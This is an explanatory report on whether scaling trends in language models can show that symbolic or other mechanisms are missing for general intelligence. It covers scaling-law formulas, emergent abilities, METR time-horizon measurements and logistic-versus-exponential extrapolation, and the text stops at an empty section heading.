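# Can scaling trends in language models show whether symbolic or other mechanisms are missing?

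## The question, and four claims it can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. For example, it can follow a question with an answer, or a description of some software with code. These models have improved steadily for most of a decade, and for much of that time developers improved them by scaling, which means making the models larger and training them on more text with more computing power while keeping the basic method the same. Some people infer from this record that more scaling will produce human-like intelligence. Others answer that present models lack a mechanism that no amount of scaling will supply, such as explicit symbol manipulation, the ability to go on learning after training, or a working model of how the world behaves.

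Whether the inference is good depends on its conclusion. "Human-like intelligence without a new kind of mechanism" can mean at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how developers make language models and what people in this dispute mean by a symbol.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes on a result. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts the weights when the network's output is wrong. They don't write in rules of grammar or arithmetic, so whatever the network learns to do about either is stored in the adjusted weights. Most leading models use the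 same network design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its distinctive operation, attention, lets the model use relevant parts of the rest of the text when it processes each part (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It does this for trillions of tokens, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To generate text with the finished network, software picks a token from the network's predictions, adds it to the text, feeds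 the longer text back in and repeats. Predicting the next token well is hard. For example, the best way to predict the digits that follow "37 × 48 =" is to multiply.

Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model produces whole answers, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In the older form, people choose the answers they prefer, while in a newer form a program checks the answers, for example by running tests on code. The AI news outlet Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to this newer form (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, 2026).

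Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "a sugar cube". A model that first wrote reasoning text compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, then answered with a coffee bean.

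Finally, a developer can connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes, or an interpreter that runs program code. The model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. The software that manages the memory, the tools and the repeated calls to the model is called the harness. The network's weights normally stay fixed, even when the model can look up its notes from an earlier job.

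Only some of this improvement comes from scaling. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early models from OpenAI, is a nearly pure case of scaling, because the number of weights went from 1.5 billion to 175 billion and the method hardly changed. Long written reasoning and training against automatic checkers came later. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and bigger training runs, but those since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (the stages after pre-training) and from extra computing at the time of use. So someone who concludes that scaling works because products keep getting better is treating at least two causes as one.

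### A rule that works for any x

In the pattern "sun, door, sun", the third word repeats the first. Anyone who has learned this rule can complete "dax, lamp, ..." with "dax", even if they have never seen the word "dax" before, and can do the same for any other first word. Someone who had learned only which words tend to follow which wouldn't know how to complete it, because they have never seen anything follow "dax, lamp".

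In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus lists four ingredients of symbol manipulation. The little pattern has all of them: a variable (the first place), an instance (dax), a temporary binding between the two, and an operation defined only in terms of the variable (repeat whatever stands in first place). Ordinary computer programs work this way throughout, and so did much early AI. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and wrote the answers as hundreds of if-then rules.

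Symbolic machinery is explicit when someone has deliberately built it in, whether as if-then rules, a program interpreter or a proof checker. A transformer has no component that its designers labelled "variable", but it might still process some things as if it had one.

### The four claims

General intelligence, or AGI, here means the ability to do the full range of human intellectual work. Someone who says scaling will or won't be enough for AGI may be affirming or denying any of the following four claims.

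- The scale-alone claim: scaling the present method, with no new kind of technique, will reach general intelligence.
- The deep-learning claim: general intelligence will descend from present neural networks, possibly with further inventions, but without hand-built symbolic machinery.
- The symbolic-need claim: general intelligence requires explicit symbolic machinery, built into the network or joined to it.
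- The human-cognition claim: human thought itself works by manipulating symbols.

Five people come up often in this report. Marcus defends both the symbolic-need claim and the human-cognition claim. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has since founded the start-up AMI Labs, rejects the scale-alone claim. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks scaling may well be enough and that nobody has shown otherwise. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety, considers this an open engineering question. Steven Pinker, a psychologist of language, doubts both that scaling will be enough and that "general intelligence" means anything. All of them except LeCun took part in a 2022 exchange about whether larger models would continue to avoid mistakes that smaller ones made.

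LeCun's position shows how the first two claims differ. He wants networks that predict a compressed, abstract summary of what happens next in the world, rather than the exact next word or pixel, alongside a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. This is a new technique, so if it turns out to be necessary, the scale-alone claim is false. But it consists entirely of neural networks, so Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), places LeCun inside the deep-learning camp. He places Marcus outside it because Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else.

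If AGI arrives, the deep-learning claim and the symbolic-need claim cannot both be true of it, but both can be false. For example, engineers might first reach AGI by joining a network to a symbolic reasoner because that was cheaper that year, when a plain network would have got there a little later. Both claims would then be false, because the first AGI would contain hand-built symbols that weren't needed to reach AGI.

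The disputants' published probabilities also differ between these claims. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander gave 90% to the prediction that AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave 66% to its doing so without a deliberate addition of neurosymbolic systems, which join a network to explicit symbolic components, and 40% to its doing so without any further paradigm shift. Each prediction includes the next, so subtracting gives 26% for deep learning reaching AGI with a new idea other than Marcus's, and 24% for it reaching AGI with hand-added symbols. His 40% is the closest to an estimate of the scale-alone claim, though he allowed for sensors and longer inputs, and his 66% matches the deep-learning claim.

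In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus replied that he was 90% confident that the field needs to shift and 80% confident that it will have to include symbol manipulation among its methods. He acknowledged that he could be right about the first and wrong about the second. Alexander also thought that a further paradigm shift, or a route other than deep learning, was more likely than not, so he and Marcus disagreed much more about symbols than about whether something is missing.

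A model may use symbols without anyone having to build them in. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, an open-weight language model, patterns like "sun, door, sun" made of randomly chosen tokens. After two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time. Inside the model, they found early layers that convert each token into a marker of its role in the pattern, middle layers that predict which role comes next, and later layers that look up the token currently filling that role. These steps look a good deal like variables and bindings, though nobody built them into the model.

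Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, then trained networks from scratch on a similar task and found that such processing depended on how varied the training data were. It still appeared after they removed features of the transformer that seemed likely to favour it. These tasks involve only three-item patterns, which are far from the full range of intellectual work, but one clear case is enough to show that a network can learn to process symbols that no engineer supplied. The symbolic-need claim is about machinery that people build in or join on. If learned symbol processing extended far enough, that claim could be false even if general intelligence depended on symbols.

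### Human-like in what it does, and in how

The word "human-like" is similarly ambiguous. A system can be human-like in what it can do or in how it does it. Alexander gives the example of Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who expected in 1979 that a machine able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. Deep Blue later played chess at that level but could not play draughts. It matched a grandmaster's play with almost none of what Hofstadter thought such play required. The same could happen across all intellectual work. AGI would then exist, but its existence would not show whether the human-cognition claim is true.

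In the essay that opens Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker separates the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether enlarging such models is the way to better AI. He illustrates the engineering question with aeroplanes, which outdo birds without working like them. Marcus also accepts the distinction. He points out that people are bad at arithmetic, but that making arithmetic errors doesn't justify calling a machine an AGI.

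Most definitions of AGI concern what a system does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight, including doing most economically valuable work at or above human level, automating scientific research, and causing economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Another of the eight, from Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), uses ten domains from a psychological theory of human cognition. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the level of a well-educated adult, with long-term memory a particular weakness. These scores also come from tests of ability, although the reference to human cognition may suggest that the definition concerns how a system works. Two systems could earn the same score through quite different internal mechanisms.

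Pinker would object to the whole list. He thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so the idea of a general one is either circular or mystical. Aaronson concedes that he has no principled definition and instead gives the example of a machine that would say whatever Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Defining AGI by the range of work, as above, avoids some of Pinker's objection because it doesn't assume that a single quantity explains performance on all the jobs. It leaves open which jobs count and how well a system must do them.

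### Which claims a performance trend can bear on

A performance trend measures what systems can do, so it bears most directly on the scale-alone claim, a forecast of how performance will change if developers keep the method and enlarge the inputs. It bears on that claim only to the extent that the method did stay the same. If the gains came from a new way of training, a rising curve may still support the deep-learning claim, provided nobody added hand-built symbolic parts. A stall would count against the scale-alone claim, but would not by itself show whether the systems lacked symbols, continual learning, a world model or something nobody has named.

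An AGI with no explicit symbolic machinery would refute the symbolic-need claim. Progress short of AGI can only make the claim less likely, and how much less depends on whether the remaining tasks are the ones where symbols were supposed to matter. A model that calls a program interpreter is already a neurosymbolic system, so its high scores are not evidence against the claim, which allows for symbolic machinery attached to the network from outside.

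A scaling trend can barely test the claim about human cognition. As Pinker notes, a model that cannot do something people do, such as understand language, can't be a good theory of how people do it, so its failure is evidence against one account of the mind. Success doesn't establish that account, because the machine may work differently from people. Testing the claim also requires comparing the mistakes that people and machines make and what they learn from. Pinker gives the example of GPT-3, which needed about half a trillion words of training. He estimates that this equals 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children are fairly good at language after three years. A larger model that made no mistakes would still differ from children in this way if it needed as many words.

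## What a scaling trend measures

A scaling trend plots some measure of performance against scale, and the smoothest trends are of prediction error, meaning how badly a model predicts the next token. Researchers can describe the relationship between scale and prediction error with a formula. People who argue about AGI care more about abilities, such as proving theorems or managing a project, and it is much less certain whether these follow prediction error. The argument from scaling to AGI needs both relationships to hold.

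### The formula for prediction error

A language model assigns some probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Its error on that token is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p. The error is 0 when p is 100%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 4.6 when p is 1%. The model's loss, L, is its average error over a large body of text.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters (essentially the network's weights). They found that the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power, as long as the other two weren't limiting it. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always changes the output by a fixed proportion. Doubling the parameters, for example, lowered the loss by about 5%. Changing the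 network's shape, for example by using fewer but wider layers, made little difference.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which the researchers estimated from their experiments.

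E is the error that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", even someone with perfect English can't be sure whether the next word is "tea" or "coffee". A/N^α is the extra error from using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from training it on a limited amount of text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but each added parameter or token helps less than the one before, and no amount of either can bring the loss below E.

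The formula helps developers divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make the network 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

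"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" then tested its conclusion against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a new model trained with the same amount of computation, had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

### Ten times the parameters and ten times the text

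Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, Chinchilla's error due to limited size is 0.083 and its error due to limited text is 0.163, so L is about 1.94.

Multiplying both N and D by ten shrinks the error due to size by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the error due to text by a factor of 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The loss falls to about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation.

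Whether that is a big improvement depends on whether the loss is measured from zero or from E. The total loss falls by only 6%, but the part above E, which is all that scaling can remove, falls by half. The model's average probability for the right token (a geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and an ideal predictor would reach 18.5%.

The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the software that made the original fit had stopped too early, and that rounding the constants for publication had made things worse. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla itself used 20. The new fit implies about 20. It also changes the worked example:

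| | Chinchilla, published constants | Ten times N and D, published constants | Chinchilla, new constants | Ten times N and D, new constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Error due to limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Error due to limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Loss (rounded separately) | 1.937 | 1.814 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

The losses predicted by the two fits differ by 0.04 for Chinchilla and by 0.07 for the model ten times larger. With the published constants, the larger model's predicted loss is very slightly below 1.817, which is the minimum for a model of any size under the new constants. That margin is far smaller than the uncertainty in E, which has a standard error of 0.03. But it shows that one fit can predict a loss that another fit to the same experiments rules out.

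The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from C4, a collection of web pages, and found an E of about 1.87. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that some of their constants depended on how text was split into tokens and had no fundamental meaning.

### What an average leaves out

The formula has no term for arithmetic or planning. L is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model gives those answers a probability of 99%, up from 1% in a smaller model. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but the average falls by less than 0.0005. The tenfold increase in size described above lowered the average by 0.12, more than two hundred times as much. The curve could therefore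 look the same whether or not a model learned arithmetic.

Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth in total without showing which technologies produced it. They left open whether lower loss would improve performance on the tasks people care about.

Under controlled conditions, a language model's loss often corresponds to its ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes that had reached the same loss by training on different amounts of text from the same collection. The models performed similarly on various tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes later work in which loss still corresponded to ability when researchers changed the network's design and even its tokens, as long as they kept the training data fixed.

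Loss tracks ability less closely when the data change. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially on tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can also improve a model's performance without changing the computing power used for pre-training. Loss is therefore a reasonable stand-in for ability within one series of similar models, but a poor one for comparing products from different companies and years, which differ in both data and post-training.

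### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On many tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, after which they did much better. The paper listed 137 such abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). If abilities really appear this way, nobody can predict them by extending the scores of smaller models. This would weaken confident forecasts of either success or failure, because neither a smooth fall in loss nor repeated failures by smaller models would show whether the next model will succeed.

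Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model can improve smoothly and still appear to jump if the score has a threshold.

For example, suppose a test asks for a sum with a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it passes with probability p^10. Raising p from 50% to 70% raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 3%, which looks like almost no progress. Raising p from 70% to 90% raises the pass rate from 3% to 35%, though the gain per digit is the same. Someone who had measured per-digit accuracy would have expected the later jump, but the model is still of little use to anyone who needs a correct sum until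 p is high.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of score accounts for some reported jumps but not all. Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed near chance until the models' loss fell below a certain value, and the threshold remained when the researchers switched to smoother scores. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during a single training run.

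Some of the remaining jumps seem to depend partly on chance, because training starts from random weights and the same network trained repeatedly on the same data can give different results. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which models of one size either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on their starting weights. Larger models succeeded more often. The 2026 paper also reports experiments on small models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten different starts for each size. An ability appeared abruptly when a network learned the attention pattern that the task required, meaning which earlier tokens to use.

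An average over many such models would rise smoothly with size, even though each model had either learned the pattern or not. A single failure is harder to interpret as a result, because a model may lack a process that another model of the same size and design learned from different starting weights. The evidence comes from small networks, so it doesn't show how often this happens in the largest ones.

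### How often scale predicts task scores

The dispute over sudden abilities began with striking examples. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common irregular behaviour is across 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss. On the others, it stayed flat, fluctuated, rose suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as the loss improved.

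The text used to measure loss could even reverse a comparison between training datasets. On one set of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when researchers measured loss on C4 text, but slower when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found different trends in three of them. On a test of common-sense questions, for instance, performance went up and down in one study and followed a clean line in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

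Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by predicting scores directly from computing power, without first predicting loss. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, on models with up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, they fitted the formula −ln Q = A/C^α to the smaller runs, where Q is the fraction of correct answers, C is the computing power, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They then used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

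These findings are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training of every model and chose popular benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues reused other people's results on a wider mix of tasks. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might make task scores easier to predict, much as better methods made neural networks easier to train. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that scores averaged over several tasks are more predictable than many of the individual scores. Averaged scores can help a developer predict whether a new model will be better overall, but not whether it will gain a particular ability.

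Two features of the Apple study also limit its use as evidence for the scale-alone claim. When fitting the formula, the researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance because those scores were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how an ability grows once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. The main formula also assumes that accuracy reaches 100% with unlimited computing power, so it can't show accuracy levelling off below that, as it would if some problems needed a mechanism that scaling couldn't supply. The researchers offer a version with a lower ceiling, but they intended it for benchmarks with mislabelled or ambiguous questions.

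Predictions across larger increases in computing power have sometimes worked. Krajewski and colleagues mention that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also reported that performance on some individual problems didn't follow the smooth average trend.

### Why "halfway to human" has no fixed meaning

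Even if scores rise predictably, saying that models are "halfway" to human ability requires a measure with an agreed zero and steps of equal size. The common measures of ability lack at least one of these.

On a four-choice test, random guessing scores 25%. Counting chance as zero and rescaling the rest, as Krajewski and colleagues did with their multiple-choice tests, turns a raw score of 62.5% into 50%. The size of a gain also depends on how it is measured. Going from 50% to 59% removes 18% of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 99% removes 90% of them. Both are gains of nine points, and the test alone can't show which is the larger gain in ability.

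Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a particular S-shaped curve as the model's ability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. On the standard version of this curve, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and give steps of different sizes. The zero point is also a convention. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150 because it changed the scale.

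A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. It is measured in minutes, which have a true zero and equal steps, but equal increases in minutes needn't be equal increases in ability. METR, a group that tests AI systems, put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, this gain is larger than all previous progress in AI combined, but it is only 1.3 doublings.

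So the same history can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Changing the scale doesn't change how the models rank, and a model that does better on a well-made test is probably better at whatever the test measures. A trend can therefore support the claim that models keep improving. Claims that ability is speeding up, slowing down or halfway to a target depend on a choice of units that nobody has justified. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57% on their AGI scale, but the remaining 43 points could be much harder to gain than the first 57.

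A forecast can avoid the problem by predicting only what was measured, such as the score on a named test by a certain date. Anyone who infers AGI from that score needs a separate argument that the test covers enough of human work.

### What each reduction in error costs

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable scaling. The power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for computing power has an exponent of about one-twentieth, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. Better algorithms have been reducing the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but in Ord's view this lowers the starting requirement without changing how steeply it rises as the loss falls.

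The best reply is that loss should not be measured from zero. Part of the loss is the unpredictability of text, which no system could remove, so halving the whole loss is a strange target. Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that distance from this floor would be a more meaningful measure. In the worked example, halving that distance took a hundred times the computing power, not a million. That is still a large increase, and the next halving would take roughly another factor of a hundred.

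Ord himself adds that companies could still afford to spend thousands of times more on computing when researchers found these laws, and that a model's practical value may rise much faster than its accuracy. Computing power grew about seventyfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and people noticed the improvement both times.

Ord's argument is therefore strongest as a claim that scaling may be too expensive, even if it could be sufficient in principle. Like Pinker, he notes how little text people need to learn, and he infers that a more efficient way of learning is possible. That gives researchers a reason to look for one, but it doesn't show that scaling the current one will fail.

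### Laws without a theory

Marcus objects in *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss* that scaling laws are "merely empirical generalizations" rather than physical laws. He says they held for a time, while there was enough fresh data and computing power, and that nobody has given a principled argument that scaling would solve reasoning or hallucinations (fluent statements that are false).

Kaplan and colleagues, who discovered the laws, partly agree. They wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of the laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. This was a real risk, because by the time their advice on model size was corrected, developers had trained several very large models on too little text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on the original experiments. The formula described the full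 set of results well, but when fitted only to smaller runs, it predicted larger ones less accurately as the gap in computing power widened.

Still, an empirical generalisation can predict new results well. Kaplan and colleagues compare their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their laws to models with at most about 16 billion parameters. From those fits they predicted that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on more text would outperform Gopher, and it did.

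In the formula, loss also depends on the amount of training text. With the published constants, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 1.85 if the text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens. That is worse than the 1.81 in the worked example, where the network and the text each grew only tenfold.

Marcus's complaint about reasoning is harder to answer. The best reply is that almost any intellectual problem can be written as text, as Ord notes, so a system that kept getting better at predicting text would eventually have to predict the answers to hard problems. This is a reason to expect some reasoning to develop. But training also rewards every other kind of prediction, and as the example of the sums showed, a rare ability can account for only a tiny part of the total reward. The loss could fall a long way before a network learned that ability, and the formula gives no estimate of how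 far.

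## How far a trend can be extended

A falling loss doesn't show when a model will gain a particular ability, so forecasters often extend a trend in ability itself, and a popular choice is METR's series of time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has called METR's tests the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* (2026). Anyone who extends the series assumes either that whatever has lengthened the horizons so far will keep doing so, or that something new will take over when it stops.

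### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes its current collection of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. These people have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Each model attempts every task six times, in a harness METR has found to suit that model, and software scores the results.

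METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 h$$

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person h minutes. The constant α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, a model with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

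A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main steps in the series. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

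A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially and makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But the estimated interval depends on the date from which the line is fitted. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Two more years at the slowest rate would turn 12 hours into about 160 hours, or four working weeks, while two years at the fastest would turn them into about 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years. Someone who accepts that growth is exponential can therefore still have little idea how far it will go.

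The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas an error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might distort the doubling time as well.

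In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but objects to the graph's vertical axis, which uses human working time to measure how hard they are. Nguyen and Fithian partly answer this objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it, then compared difficulty with human time. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole collection, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

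### Readings near the top of the scale

METR can only find a model's limit if the collection contains enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimated limit of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

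Longer tasks would raise that limit, but they might not continue the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could rise unusually slowly or steeply beyond the longest current tasks, which take about 30 hours. A bend in the chart might then come from the new tasks, not the models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

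METR's older tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, which is uncommon in a job. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the benchmark with records of research work at Google and OpenAI. By his calculation, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

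A constant gap of that size would only delay what a forecast predicts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon doubled every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening because horizons on real work are growing more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does report rapid improvement on research tasks of two to four hours, with its agents' estimated success rising from 23% to 46% between March and October. But success in October varied from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing one kind of specialised code. The benchmark trend could continue for years without showing how soon the weakest of these abilities will catch up.

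### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

No horizon can double forever, so the growth must eventually slow. The usual model of growth that slows is an S-curve, or sigmoid, and its commonest form is the logistic curve:

$$H(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

H is the horizon at time t, K is its ceiling, and r is the early growth rate. The inflection date, t₀, is when H reaches half of K and the hours gained each month start to shrink.

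Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so H is very close to the ordinary exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). A higher ceiling with a later inflection date gives almost the same early curve, so early data can't show where the ceiling is.

Suppose that the ceiling is 24 hours and that the horizon at first doubles every four months:

| Time | Exponential | S-curve |
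|---|---|---|
| 12 months before inflection | 3.0 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 8 months before | 6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 4 months before | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| Inflection date | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 4 months after | 48 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 months after | 192 hours | 21 hours |

Even at the inflection date, the two curves differ only by a factor of two. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so a single estimate could easily fail to show a difference of that size. Several low estimates in a row would be better evidence, but METR tests every model on the same tasks, and a fault in those tasks could bias several estimates in the same direction.

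METR does not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. That instability is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling. The lack of slowing is much weaker evidence about whether a ceiling is near, because data from the first half of a logistic curve would look the same.

### A forecast that growth had already slowed

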